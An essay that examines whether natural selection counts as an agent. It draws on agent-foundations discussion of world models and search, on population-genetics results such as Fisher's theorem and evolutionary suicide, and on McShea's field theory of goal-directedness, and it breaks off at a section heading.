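# Is evolution an agent? Goals, world models and search in natural selection

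## Where does the question come from, and what would count as an answer?

Natural selection is the change in a population that results when heritable variants differ in how well they survive and reproduce. Charles Darwin and Alfred Wallace discovered it, and Darwin used it to explain how something as intricate as the vertebrate eye could arise without a designer. An agent, in the ordinary sense, is something that acts for a purpose based on what it knows, such as a person, an animal or perhaps a company. Darwin's theory removed the need for an agent to explain the eye, yet some writers on the theory of agents have asked whether natural selection is itself an agent, though a slow and scattered one. Populations seem to pursue survival, their genomes carry traces of the environments their ancestors lived in, and over many generations they find solutions that no individual worked out.

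The question came up in this form in 2022, in the comments under a post by John Wentworth, who works in agent foundations. That field tries to define mathematically what an agent is, mostly with AI safety in mind. Wentworth's *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022) set out the conjecture that a system which robustly steers far-away parts of the world into a small portion of their possible states very probably contains a world model and a search process. Another researcher, Thomas Kwa, had already offered a $5,000 bounty for this conjecture. Alex Flint asked whether a single system that steered without either would be enough to disprove it, and brainstormed four candidates. The last was an animal species that spreads from its first home and alters the places it colonises. Flint suggested treating all the generations that went through selection before the spread as the controller,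 and the individual animals as something like messages or missiles, so that the whole looks like slow but fairly robust remote control.

The beavers of Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, come close to a real instance. According to *Introduced beaver improve growth of non‐native trout in Tierra del Fuego*, people released twenty-five pairs of North American beavers there in 1946 to start a felt industry, and their descendants have altered 30 to 50 per cent of the length of the streams. In *Mapping the status of the North American beaver invasion*, Huertas Herrera, Lencinas and colleagues (2020) counted 206,203 dams in aerial images of the archipelago. More than three quarters stood in forest, but about 27,000 were in open steppe and tundra. Where a dam floods the land, the ground turns to meadow and seems to stay that way, and many native species cannot live on it. The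 fur business failed, nobody planned the meadows, and it would be odd to think that any beaver pictured the finished landscape. The beavers brought with them a disposition to fell trees and dam streams, which selection had shaped in their ancestors on another continent.

Adam Jermyn, replying to Flint, answered the other three candidates. A nuclear bomb rearranges everything around it, but by brute force, and it does the same thing wherever it goes off. A program that takes over computers through a security hole stops working once somebody patches the hole. A virus that leaves a whole population coughing will lose to immunity and vaccines if it cannot evolve, and if it can, it starts to look like the spreading species. Jermyn found the species the most confusing of the four. Natural selection "kind of has a world model", Jermyn wrote, in the sense that organisms have DNA adapted to the world.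 It also kind of has a planning process, though a "super myopic" one in which individuals choose mates. Needing so many caveats made Jermyn suspect that world model and planning process "may not be the right concepts", and Flint agreed.

Mate choice is weak evidence that evolution plans, because the animals do the choosing, and selection also works on viruses, which don't choose mates. The remark about DNA is more plausible, because an adapted genome does reflect a particular environment. Whether that makes the genome a model depends on what natural selection does to it and on what counts as a model.

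### Natural selection in outline

In 1970 the geneticist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* discusses. The individuals in a population must differ in form, physiology and behaviour. The different kinds must survive and reproduce at different rates. Fitness must also be heritable, meaning that parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to future generations. Darwin illustrated his argument with wolves. Long-legged wolves run faster, catch more prey and starve less often, so they leave more young, who also have long legs, and over many generations long legs spread through the population. Philosophers have since found gaps in Lewontin's list. For example, a variant that leaves as many offspring as its rivals in half the time will also spread, though it is no fitter if fitness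 is just the number of offspring.

A lineage is a line of ancestors and descendants. *Biological Lineages in Philosophical Focus* reports that biologists and philosophers usually define it as a genealogical sequence of biological entities. This definition is broad enough to cover genes, cells or whole species. People who ask whether evolution is an agent are mostly thinking of a population over many generations.

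Fitness has a more exact meaning. LibreTexts' *One-Locus Models of Selection*, a textbook chapter on population genetics, defines the absolute fitness of a type as the expected number of offspring of an individual of that type. "Expected" matters: a fast wolf that lightning happens to kill was not an unfit wolf. From this definition the central rule of the theory follows in two steps. Suppose a population contains two types that breed true, that the first makes up a share p of it, and that their fitnesses are W₁ and W₂. Each type's numbers in the next generation are its present numbers times its fitness. The average fitness across the population, W̄, is pW₁ + (1 − p)W₂, so the first type's share of the next generation is

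p′ = p × W₁ / W̄

A variant's frequency in the next generation is its current frequency times its fitness divided by mean fitness. If a tenth of the population leave three offspring each and the rest leave two, mean fitness is 2.1, and the fitter type goes from 10 per cent to about 14 in one generation and 20 in the next. Its growth slows as it becomes common, because it raises mean fitness towards its own. Only the ratio of the two fitnesses affects the shares, so fitnesses of 0.3 and 0.2 would give the same percentages while the population shrank towards zero.

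LibreTexts applies the rule to a macaque infected with SHIV, a monkey virus that carries a piece of HIV. Twelve weeks after infection, researchers gave the animal a drug against an enzyme the virus needs to copy itself, and the amount of virus in its blood began to fall. But a resistant mutant, undetectable in week 13, had replaced every other variant by week 20, and the virus rebounded. The chapter gives an effective population of 150,000 viruses and a generation time of about a day, and about 65 per cent of the viruses were resistant four weeks into the treatment. If the mutation began as a single copy when the treatment started, those figures imply that a resistant virus left about 1.6 times as many descendants per day as a susceptible one.

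From the outside, this looks like evasion. A contributor to the online discussion *I used to define “agent” as “both a searcher and a controller”* considers a similar case, a virus that keeps mutating while someone tries to wipe it out, and sees a straightforward sense in which evolution steers the world towards states where the virus still exists. Jermyn also used the evolving pathogen as an example, alongside the spreading species. Yet the apparent evasion results from one kind of virus copying itself faster than another in the presence of a drug.

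The same rule holds for any number of types. In *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic*, Harper (2009) gives each type its own fitness, which can depend on the make-up of the whole population, so a type may do well when rare and badly when common. In its simplest form, the rule describes large populations without mutation, sex or other sources of variation, as Shalizi (2009) notes in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*. It also leaves out genetic drift, the random change in frequencies from one generation to the next. The lack of new variation matters more for the question of agency, because a type whose share is zero stays at zero, however fit it would have been. The rule only changes the shares of existing types, and anything new has to come from mutation or from the reshuffling of genes in sexual reproduction.

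Biologists and philosophers use "natural selection" both for the sorting alone and for Darwin's whole repeated cycle of variation, inheritance and reproduction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls these the "focused" and "capacious" usages. Anyone who holds that natural selection searches for new solutions has to mean the whole cycle, because sorting alone would run out of candidates.

### Behaviour and structure

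Someone who accepts everything in the macaque story could still ask whether the lineage of viruses was an agent. They could be asking about what the lineage did or about what was going on inside it. Wentworth's conjecture is about how the two are linked, so it needs a separate definition of each. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024) describes agent-like behaviour as making the world take a different course from its default one, and counts the behaviour as more agent-like the more specific the target. An observer can judge this without looking inside the system. Agent-like structure is a kind of process inside the system. According to *Behavior versus structure*, the difference matters in practice because agent-like behaviour in some situations doesn't guarantee it in others, whereas a system with agent-like structure would carry the behaviour over.

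*The ground of optimization* offers a test. It looks for systems that move from a broad range of starting configurations to a small set of target ones, and keep doing so when something disturbs them. Billiard balls on a table fail, since moving one of them changes where they all come to rest. A ball in a valley passes weakly. A tree passes easily, since it can grow a new trunk after being cut down at the base. But the tree can't be divided into a part that optimises and a part that is optimised. The essay also denies that natural selection drives an individual tree's growth, though selection may explain why trees that grow this way exist. Likewise, beavers build their dams without any help from selection during the building. Flint's example therefore works only if the "system" includes the ancestors, because an observer who arrived in Tierra del Fuego in 1946 and looked no further back would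 find only the beavers steering.

The usual starting point for defining agent-like structure is a suggestion by Scott Garrabrant, whose short 2019 post raised the problem within agent foundations, as Dovetail's *Agent structure problem* recounts. He suggested that a system has this structure if it has a world model and a goal, and searches over its possible outputs for one that the model predicts will lead to the goal. He offered this as one possibility and expected most of the words in it to need further definition. A world model might be anything that shares a lot of information with its surroundings, and "search" is hard to define broadly enough to include everything that ought to count. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* uses a similar definition. Its world model starts out uninformed and is updated with each observation. A planning module proposes actions and uses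 the model to predict their outcomes, and the agent picks the outcome that ranks best under a representation of its values.

Wentworth requires the search and the world model to be distinct subsystems. The search must take in a problem or goal, from a fairly broad range, and return a plan, with nothing else significant passing between it and the rest of the system. The world model must take in observations and answer queries from the search, and the goal itself probably refers to things that the model represents. Wentworth expresses the separation as a Markov blanket, a statistical boundary. Given what has crossed the interface, anything else that leaks through is only noise. A proof that a system acts just as if it had a model and a search would earn "no credit", because the conjecture already assumes such behaviour.

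A lineage has trouble meeting this standard. It would need one part that could take a new problem and return a solution, and another that could answer queries about the environment. DNA is the only obvious candidate for the model, but it is also the recipe for the body that selection tests, and these two jobs are not separated in any way that resembles Wentworth's interfaces.

Flint doubted that the standard was the right one, and sketched a program to show why. The program starts with a plan, samples several possible models of the world, adjusts the plan slightly to suit each one (giving more weight to models that fit the evidence better), and repeats. Given enough time, it should reach the same plan as an agent with a separate world model, though it generally needs more computation. Yet it never stores its overall picture of the world anywhere, and someone who had only the machine code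 might be unable to tell its modelling from its planning. The program clearly lacks Wentworth's modules, but whether it meets Garrabrant's looser wording is arguable.

Flint's second example is closer to evolution. A computer sends out simple robots, each with a fixed routine and no ability to plan. Every day it picks out the robots that collected the most of some resource and deploys more like them. The robots improve, but it is difficult to point to a world model or a planning process; if they exist, they are spread across the computer, the robots and the world. In a faster version, the computer collects video from the robots, trains a predictor of how well any given routine would do, and searches for routines that the predictor rates highly. The predictor is a world model and the search over it is planning, and both are easy to find. Flint concluded that the separate model and planner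 had arisen as a way to speed up a less tidy process, and may be only one of several ways to organise information for action. This is a good reason not to treat Wentworth's modules as the definition of agency. But natural selection resembles the computer without the predictor, so anyone who finds agent-like structure in a lineage should be able to say what plays the predictor's part. Even then, Wentworth's conjecture would need an exact statement before we could tell whether the spreading species refutes it.

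"Evolution is an agent" therefore runs together at least four claims, and a person can hold some of them while denying the rest.

1. Evolution optimises. In the plainest sense, selection drives some quantity upward, and fitness and survival are the obvious candidates. Anyone who asserts this has to name the quantity and give the conditions under which it rises. A stricter sense is also in circulation. *There are meaningful distinctions between evolution and other processes referred to as “optimisers”* borrows it from Hubinger and colleagues (2019), for whom an optimiser searches internally for options that score well on an objective represented inside it. That is already a claim about structure.

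2. Evolution is goal-directed. A lineage would have to get back on course after a disturbance, and reach the same outcome from many starting points. Observation can bear on this directly, and the claim could be true even if nothing in the lineage represented the outcome.

3. Evolution has agent-like structure. Here the evidence would have to locate a world model, a goal and a search, and show that the search uses the model's predictions to choose what happens next. On Wentworth's version it would also have to show that model and search are separable.

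4. Evolution is usefully described as an agent. This depends on whether talk of aims and knowledge predicts or explains anything that frequencies and fitnesses do not already cover. The contributor who saw evolution steering the virus accepts that evolution is an optimiser and denies that it is an agent, partly because a process so widely distributed has no clear boundary around it. It also matters what the description applies to, since the philosopher Samir Okasha treats calling an evolved organism an agent as a different move from calling natural selection one.

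## Does natural selection pursue survival, or maximise anything at all?

People usually say that evolution maximises survival, but this is incomplete unless they specify whose survival. An individual can die so that its relatives live, and a gene can spread while harming the animals that carry it. Biologists have mostly considered fitness instead. The philosopher Jonathan Birch writes in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness* that evolutionary ecologists often assume selection maximises fitness, while most population geneticists doubt that this assumption is justifiable.

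### Whose survival?

In Brazil, workers of the ant *Forelius pusillus* seal the entrance to their nest at the end of each day, and some of them do it from the outside. Those workers die during the cold night, but their sisters are safer. Birch's review of Okasha's *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018) opens with these ants, whose behaviour is hard to reconcile with the idea that selection aims at the survival of individuals. The behaviour makes more sense if we count copies of genes. Sisters share many genes, so a gene that leads a few workers to die outside can still leave more copies of itself by protecting the sisters inside.

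Genes are a better candidate in general, because a gene that gets more copies of itself into the next generation becomes more common whatever it does to its bearers. It can spread even if it gives them fewer offspring on average. Birch's review describes a case devised by the economist Arthur Robson. One gene makes its bearers take a gamble that yields either 1 or 9 offspring with equal probability, and a rival gene makes them take one that yields 1 or 8. Any individual that wants offspring should prefer the first gamble, but the second gene wins if everyone with the first gene shares a single coin toss each generation, as when a dry summer hits everybody at once, while each bearer of the second gets its own toss. The second gene then multiplies by about 4.5 in every generation, whereas the first multiplies by 9 in good generations and by 1 in bad ones, which compounds to an average of 3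 per generation.

Gene survival is hard to treat as a goal of natural selection, though, because rival genes cannot all survive. When the drug-resistant virus replaced the susceptible viruses in the macaque, selection with the goal of preserving both sets of genes would have had to favour and oppose the same outcome. We can instead treat each gene as having its own goal, but then the genes are the agents and selection is only the contest between them.

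Several decades ago, biologists gave up the idea that evolution generally works for the survival of the species, though people outside biology still often say it does. *The Meaning of Death*, an article on cell suicide in parasites, complains that the idea persists in statements about co-operation helping a species to survive. Selection can adapt a whole group to a common purpose in exceptional circumstances, but competition between the members usually destroys any common good their co-operation has produced.

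### The adaptive landscape

Mean fitness looks like a more promising candidate for what selection maximises. In the 1930s Sewall Wright, a founder of population genetics, pictured a landscape in which height stands for mean fitness. Selection pushes a population uphill until it reaches a peak. A valley may separate that peak from a higher one, which would explain why organisms are well adapted but not perfect.

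In the simplest case the picture is right. In the earlier example of types that leave three offspring and two, mean fitness rises from 2.1 to about 2.14 in one generation. The size of the step follows from the frequency rule. If two types breed true and have fixed fitnesses W₁ and W₂, the first type's share p changes by p(1 − p)(W₁ − W₂)/W̄. Each unit of that change alters mean fitness by W₁ − W₂, so mean fitness rises by

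p(1 − p)(W₁ − W₂)² / W̄

The numerator is the variance in fitness, a measure of how much fitness differs between individuals. Variance cannot be negative, so mean fitness cannot fall, and it stops rising only when all individuals are equally fit. The same holds in sexual species if fitness depends on a single position in the genome (a locus), individuals mate at random, fitness does not depend on how common each type is, and the types differ only in how well they survive. Birch points out that the result no longer holds if any of these assumptions fails.

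Patrick Moran showed in 1964 that with a second locus, mean fitness no longer depends on gene frequencies alone, a population can come to rest where the fitness landscape is not level, and mean fitness may fall from one generation to the next. *The Effect of Epistasis in the Standard Two-Locus Model* (Deakin, 1973) lists these three negative results.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that each organism carries one copy of each gene, and that gene A works well with B, and a with b, while the mixed pairs Ab and aB halve fitness. A population that is half AB and half ab has a mean fitness of 1. If it mates at random, half of the matings are between unlike partners, and if the genes sort independently, half of the offspring of those matings get a mixed pair. A quarter of the next generation therefore has half fitness, and the mean drops to 0.875. The frequencies of A and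 B haven't changed, so no map that plots mean fitness against gene frequencies could give both values. The drop in this example comes entirely from the shuffling of genes. In Moran's model selection and shuffling act together, and selection favours genes for how well they do in their present combinations, which offspring may not inherit.

A gene can even spread while lowering everyone's fitness if selection is frequency-dependent, meaning that a variant's fitness depends on how common it and its rivals are. Birch cites an early treatment by Sacks in 1967, in which selection takes a population to a stable equilibrium at a fitness minimum. In later models, populations settle at such a minimum and then split into diverging branches, because any slightly different mutant can invade.

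### Evolving to extinction

A simple model shows how far selection can lower a population's mean fitness. In a large population of co-operators and defectors, offspring take after their parents, and everyone has a baseline fitness of 0.6. Each co-operator gives up 0.2 of its fitness to produce a benefit of 1, which everybody shares equally, including defectors. If co-operators make up a share p of the population, each of them leaves 0.4 + p offspring and each defector leaves 0.6 + p. Mean fitness is 0.6 + 0.8p.

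| Co-operators' share | Offspring per co-operator | Offspring per defector | Mean fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1.39 | 1.59 | 1.39 |
| 75% | 1.15 | 1.35 | 1.20 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| 25% | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 1% | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

A population of co-operators alone would grow by 40 per cent a generation, and a population of defectors alone would shrink by 40 per cent. Yet a defector always leaves 0.2 more offspring than a co-operator, so the defectors' share rises in every generation. Suppose a population starts with 990 co-operators and ten defectors, and food is unlimited. It grows to about 3.1 million by generation 32, but by then co-operators make up less than half of it and the decline has begun. The population is back under 1,000 by generation 54, and by generation 68 the expected number of survivors is less than one.

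In this population, selection itself turns growth into decline and keeps favouring defectors throughout the decline. This counts against the idea that selection pursues survival. A decline caused by an external shock such as a drought would not, since an agent can fail at what it pursues. Ecologists call it evolutionary suicide when a population adapts in a way that compromises its own persistence. *Cannibalism prevents evolutionary suicide of ontogenetic omnivores in life‐history intraguild predation systems* reports that this appears in many ecological models but that few experimenters have studied it.

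Two of the few are Francesca Fiegna and Gregory Velicer, who worked with the soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus*. When these bacteria starve, tens of thousands of cells gather into a mound, where a small minority become hardy spores and many of the rest die. The cells co-ordinate by chemical signals. Some mutants hardly make the signals and produce few or no spores by themselves, but in a mixture they exploit other cells' signals and form more than their share of spores. In *Competitive fates of bacterial social parasites* (2003), Fiegna and Velicer followed mixtures of such cheaters and normal bacteria through repeated rounds of starvation and regrowth. According to *MyxoEE-2*, a web page on the experiment, three genetically distinct cheaters each began as 1 per cent of a separate mixture with the same co-operator. Each mixture went through five cycles of growth in rich broth followed by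 five days of starvation on agar plates.

In some cases cheaters and co-operators continued to live together, because the cheaters' advantage depended on how common they were. In others, cheating caused a crash that wiped out the cheaters and spared some co-operators, and some whole populations went extinct. The invented population above is harsher than *Myxococcus* in one respect, since its defectors have the advantage at every frequency. *Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms* reports that cheaters of this kind have increased rapidly in repeated laboratory experiments, with large crashes and even extinctions in some of them.

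One lineage recovered when a cheater mutated into a new co-operator, which Velicer's group named Phoenix. It displaced the original co-operator, and its parent strain could not cheat on it. Live Science's *Starving Bacteria Cooperate to Make 'Superstrain'* attributed the recovery to a single mutation and added that most of the mixed populations had died out. Those populations needed such a mutation just as much, so it would be wrong to see Phoenix as a rescue.

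Lynn, De Leenheer and Schuster (2024), in *Putting theory to the test*, ran a cleaner test with another bacterium, *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. They fed it gelatin, which the cells can use only after releasing enzymes that take resources to make and that break down the gelatin for every cell nearby. The cheaters were mutants that do not respond to the signal for making the enzymes. They barely grew alone, but mixed with normal cells they rose from 1 to 4.3 per cent of the population in 36 hours. For the main experiment the bacteria lived in a chemostat, a vessel with fresh medium constantly flowing in and culture flowing out, so a population washes away unless it keeps dividing. Two cultures of co-operators held steady for about eight days. Four others started with 10 per cent cheaters. In three of these, the cheaters reached about 80 per cent and the bacteria became too sparse to detect. The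 fourth thinned to about a sixth of the density of the all-co-operator cultures, although cheaters became rarer in it.

The researchers had added the cheaters, and co-operators in a well-stirred vessel cannot keep their benefits to themselves. But cheaters also arise on their own. In the two cultures that started with only co-operators, 3 per cent of the cells in one and 5 per cent in the other had stopped making the enzymes by the end.

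### What Fisher's theorem proves

In 1930 the statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher published what he called the fundamental theorem of natural selection, which states that the rate of increase in a population's fitness equals its genetic variance in fitness. He likened it to the second law of thermodynamics. Because variance is never negative, the theorem seems to rule out everything in the last few pages, and many readers took it as proof that populations climb Wright's landscape. Fisher vigorously rejected that reading and had constructed an example in which mean fitness falls. In *Wright's adaptive landscape versus Fisher's fundamental theorem*, Frank (2011) argues that the two men, who quarrelled for over thirty years, produced theories of incommensurable kinds, and that it is a mistake to treat these theories as rival answers to one question.

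What Fisher had meant remained a puzzle until Price (1972), in *Fisher's 'fundamental theorem' made clear*, worked it out. The theorem begins by dividing up fitness among genes. Take a single locus where each individual carries two gene copies, and give every variant i a number βᵢ, its average effect. The fitness of an individual with variants i and j is then

Wᵢⱼ = βᵢ + βⱼ + a remainder

where the βs are the numbers that make the squared remainders as small as possible across the population. The remainders average zero, so mean fitness is twice the sum of each variant's frequency times its average effect. From one generation to the next the frequencies change, and the average effects may change as well. Fisher's theorem covers only the change in frequencies, with the average effects held at their old values. In Birch's version for separate generations it reads

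2 Σ (pᵢ′ − pᵢ) βᵢ = V / W̄

Here V is the additive genetic variance, the part of the variation in fitness that the average effects account for. (Fisher worked in continuous time, where there is no division by mean fitness.) The equation is exactly true, but it isn't enough to tell whether fitness will rise.

The same division applies to types that breed true, so the co-operators and defectors can illustrate the difference. When each is half of the population, co-operators have a fitness of 0.9, defectors 1.1, and the mean is 1. A generation later, co-operators make up 45 per cent. If the two fitnesses had not changed, the mean would now be 0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 1.1, or 1.01. That rise of 0.01 is exactly the variance divided by the mean, as the theorem states. But because fewer co-operators now supply the benefit, everybody's fitness has dropped by 0.05, and the actual mean is 0.96.

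Fisher counted that 0.05 as a deterioration of the environment. He treated the other genes in the population as part of a gene's environment, so a change in their proportions counted as environmental change, as a change in the weather would. Price accepted this as a coherent way to divide up the total. On this reading, selection always improves a species' fitness for the conditions of an instant earlier. The conditions then change, partly because of the improvement, so Price concluded that mean fitness is "about as likely to decrease under natural selection as to increase".

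Price also explained why Fisher cared little about the total. A species whose numbers kept growing would overrun the earth, and one whose numbers kept shrinking would die out, so over long periods the average growth rate has to stay near zero. Fisher was interested in the upward push that offsets a constant deterioration.

Warren Ewens, who brought Price's reading to the attention of population geneticists in 1989, and Birch both deny that this push should be called the work of natural selection. Their case is strong in the example, where mean fitness fell by 0.05 because selection had replaced co-operators with defectors. Attributing the gain of 0.01 to selection and the loss to the environment is a choice about how to divide up the change. Okasha once proposed that the theorem gives the change selection would cause in a constant environment, if "environment" is broad enough to include the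 other genes. Birch replies that where fitness depends on frequency, selection cannot act without changing this environment, so Okasha's claim applies only where mean fitness was going to rise anyway.

### Organisms that act as if they were maximising

A defender of maximisation can turn from the population's average to the individual. Ecologists often ask what an animal would do if it were trying to leave as many offspring as possible, and then find that real animals do something close to it. The biologist Alan Grafen set out to justify this practice with a project called formal Darwinism, which connects two pieces of mathematics. The first, Price's equation, gives the change in any inherited score, such as the number of copies of a gene, as its covariance with the number of offspring, divided by the average number of offspring. The second, the optimisation programme, comes from economics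 and consists of a set of available options and a quantity to maximise.

Grafen proved four links between changes in gene frequency and how close individuals come to the best available phenotype (form and behaviour). If every individual has the best available phenotype, no gene's frequency is expected to change, and no available alternative would spread if it appeared. The converse is also true. If all individuals fall equally short of the best, no gene's frequency is expected to change for now, but some available alternative would spread if it appeared. If individuals differ in fitness, each gene's frequency is expected to change in proportion to its covariance with fitness.

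The proofs assume that there is no mutation, that a parent's gene copies are equally likely to be passed on, and that all individuals face the same problem. Grafen's 2002 version also excluded social interaction and frequency dependence. A 2006 version allowed social behaviour by changing the maximised quantity to inclusive fitness, which also counts an individual's effects on its relatives' reproduction, but it still excluded frequency dependence.

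Birch thinks the links are sound but do not establish what ecologists want, which is that evolution comes to rest where organisms are doing their best. Suppose that individuals with one copy each of variants A and B have the best phenotype, and that the whole population is AB. Nobody could do better, so by Grafen's criteria selection has nothing to act on. Yet after one round of random mating, half of the population is AA or BB and no longer optimal. A population can also stop evolving while some of its members are far from optimal. In the textbook model of sickle-cell anaemia, one copy of a gene protects against malaria and two copies cause the anaemia. Selection holds the gene at a steady frequency at which some people are always born with two copies.

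Peter Hammerstein has answered that such resting places are temporary. Hammerstein compares an evolving population to a streetcar that may halt at several stops before its last one. At the last stop, new mutations have got round the genetic obstacles and each organism's behaviour is the best reply to that of the others. This is plausible if the environment stays the same for long enough and the right mutations turn up, but theory cannot guarantee either condition. Some populations may have no last stop. If types beat each other as in rock-paper-scissors, each type spreads and then gives way to the next, without cumulative improvement.

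Even complete success would not give natural selection a goal. In the doomed population, defecting is the best strategy whatever the others do. When only defectors are left, each maximises its own fitness given how the others behave, but the population shrinks by 40 per cent a generation. If anything here aims to maximise fitness, it is the organisms.

Okasha reviews the adaptive landscape, Fisher's theorem and Grafen's project in *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, and concludes that theory does not support the general claim that selection maximises fitness. Robert Wilson's review of the book quotes Okasha's conclusion that belief in well-adapted organisms has to rest "on empirical rather than theoretical grounds". Selection can still produce a good deal of adaptation, and biologists have found traits that come close to the best available. Maximisation needs special conditions, so Birch suggests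 treating a near-optimal trait as evidence that those conditions held while it evolved.

### A goal that moves

These points don't quite refute the view that evolution has a goal, because an agent's goal needn't be fixed or far-sighted. A person may want only to be richer than the neighbours, keep wanting this as the neighbours change, and end up bankrupt. Selection could likewise have the goal of increasing whatever is fittest under present conditions, which is close to Price's reading of Fisher. Such a goal is compatible with extinction, since a short-sighted agent can ruin itself.

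I​t is a coherent reply, and it isn't circular so long as someone can measure fitness before seeing which type spreads. Lynn and colleagues could tell from a 36-hour culture that the mutants had the advantage, and in most of the later cultures the mutants took over. But the reply gives up most of what made the original claim interesting. People who say that evolution pursues survival expect it to keep a lineage in existence through changing circumstances. An aim of favouring today's fitter variant supports no such expectation, and predicts nothing that the frequency rule did not already predict. A ball on a surface that tilts as it rolls also heads for whatever is downhill at the moment. (A lineage might still be directed at some outcome without maximising anything, for example if it returned to the same form after disturbances.)

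### Does selection favour existence?

Another proposal replaces fitness with existence. Perhaps selection's goal is for things to last, and reproduction is one way of lasting. The commenter who saw evolution steering the world towards states where a virus still exists held a similar view. The obvious worry is that this amounts to saying that what persists persists, and we don't infer a goal from persistence alone when granite outlasts a sandcastle.

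To go beyond that, the proposal has to identify things that compete to last, find a difference between them, and show that the difference makes one outlast another. Some biologists believe this is possible even for things that never reproduce. Lenton, Kohler and colleagues argue in *Survival of the Systems* that natural selection can work through differences in persistence alone, and they want to apply this to ecosystems. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) gives the example of the modern nitrogen cycle, which has lasted for around 2.7 billion years while the species that carry out its steps have changed. The paper also raises the awkward question of what selection could mean here, when the earth has only one nitrogen cycle.

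Boyle, Moody and colleagues (2025) offer an answer with a computer model in *Persistence selection between simulated biogeochemical cycle variants for their distinct effects*. In the model, an essential nutrient exists in three chemical forms, and four species of microbe, A to D, convert one form into another. The nutrient can cycle by two routes, one using species A and B and the other using C, D and B. Each route, together with the genes behind it, counts as a competitor. The by-products of A and B react with a reservoir elsewhere in the climate system. When the reservoir runs out, the climate shifts abruptly and holds back the growth of C, so the longer route collapses and the shorter one takes over.

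In the model, selection among genes never favours the genes of one route over those of the other, and the outcome depends on the climate. In one pair of simulations, the shorter route won when the climate ran ten times slower than the biology, but nothing happened when it ran twenty times slower. Boyle and colleagues see a real counterpart in the rise of oxygen about 2.3 billion years ago. Microbes that released oxygen made most of the planet uninhabitable for communities that could not tolerate it, which helped the oxygen-based way of life last.

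So selection for persistence can be a meaningful idea, because the model specifies the side effect separately from the winner's survival, and when Boyle and colleagues vary the side effect's strength without changing the genes' fitnesses, the result changes. But their findings give little support to the idea that evolution in general has existence as its goal. They put the chance that all the necessary steps occur together at roughly one in twenty, and expect the process to matter only in rare, major upheavals. The process doesn't build complex adaptations bit by bit, as ordinary selection does. The winning route can also leave less of the nutrient in circulation than before. They stress that a genotype with a short-term advantage will spread even if it eventually drives itself extinct.

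Thomas (2026), in *Selection for Function, Persistence, and Darwinian Evolution*, distinguishes Darwinian selection, which needs heritable differences in reproduction, from the persistence of things such as tumours and networks of molecules that have no clear reproduction at the relevant level. This distinction also helps explain the bacterial example. If many populations of *Myxococcus* live in the soil and cheaters ruin some of them, a biologist who samples the soil will find the others. Populations that happen to have some check on cheating will be over-represented, so evolution may seem to have been protecting them, even if cheaters had the advantage inside every population where they arose.

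## Can a lineage be directed at a goal that nothing in it represents?

A homing torpedo has a target without maximising anything. If a current pushes it off course, it turns back towards the ship, and it can reach the ship from many launching points. Sommerhoff in 1950, and later the philosopher Ernest Nagel, took these two abilities as the marks of goal-directed behaviour: persistence, which is returning to a path towards a goal after a disturbance, and plasticity, which is finding such a path from many starting points. An observer can check for both without opening the torpedo, so they are suitable tests for a lineage, where nothing in an ancestral population describes the form its descendants will take.

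### Guidance from outside

Daniel McShea, a biologist at Duke University, has built an account of goal-directedness on these two marks and applied it to evolution. His account, called field theory, locates the guidance outside the thing that behaves purposefully. In *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept* (2023), Babcock and McShea describe such a thing as being inside a larger physical structure, a field, that acts on it wherever it goes. The torpedo travels through the sound coming from the ship. A dung beetle uses the light of the Milky Way to roll its ball in a straight line away from the dung pile, and beetles became disoriented when researchers fitted them with shields that blocked the sky. Because the field extends over the whole region, it can redirect the beetle after any stumble (persistence) and from any starting point (plasticity). The beetle also needs its nerves and muscles,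 but without the sky they hold no information about which way is straight.

The theory fits one of its standard examples badly. Sea turtles use the earth's magnetic field to find the beach where they hatched, and Babcock and McShea treat the field as the turtle's only source of information about its path home. But hatchlings seem to imprint on the local pattern of the field, so an adult must carry some record of its own beach. The turtle gets its position from the field and its destination from this record, so two turtles from different beaches would swim in different directions if released at the same spot.

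A bacterium climbing a gradient of food needs no such record, and McShea compares lineages with bacteria. The bacterium senses the concentration around it and adjusts its swimming so that it moves, on average, towards more food. As McShea and Babcock explain in *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology* (2024), the resistance of the water and faults in its own steering keep turning it aside, but it recovers because it can still sense the gradient, unless it has left it. It can also enter the gradient at any point and start climbing at once.

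McShea matches each step to something in evolution. The species replaces the bacterium, and he treats it as a single particle. In the 1970s, palaeontologists did the same to study how species form and die out in large numbers, and the philosopher David Hull argued that a species is an individual, partly because it has a beginning and an end. The field is the species' ecology, which includes all the physical and biological conditions that affect which variants do well. It covers the species' whole range and acts in many more dimensions than a food gradient, since it can favour longer rows of teeth, a slower metabolism and a new coat colour all at once. Random variation replaces the water's resistance, and selection brings the species back on course. Unlike a bacterium, which changes course by swimming differently, a species changes course only because some of its members leave fewer young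 than others.

McShea's main example is the white-throated rail. More than 130,000 years ago, rails from Madagascar reached the island of Aldabra in the Seychelles, where there were probably no predators. Flight was no longer useful, and wind could blow a flying bird out to sea, so the rails evolved a flightless form. The sea later rose over the island and the flightless birds died out. When the island re-emerged, rails from Madagascar colonised it again and lost flight again. McShea regards the repetition as plasticity. He also supposes that chance variation threatened to divert the birds many times, which would make their arrival at flightlessness a case of persistence. The evidence for both is thin, because the two populations came from the same species and so hardly differ in starting point, and nobody observed the diversions.

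Field theory also requires the field to stay stable for much longer than the changes it guides take. Aldabra stayed free of predators while the rails lost flight, but where fitness is frequency-dependent, the relevant conditions change as fast as the population does. The co-operators and defectors of the previous section may therefore have no field in McShea's sense. Yet they pass the behavioural tests of persistence and plasticity, because any mixture of the two moves towards all defectors, and would do so again if somebody added more co-operators. A lineage can therefore move towards extinction with as much persistence and plasticity as towards any other outcome.

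### Which trends would have a goal

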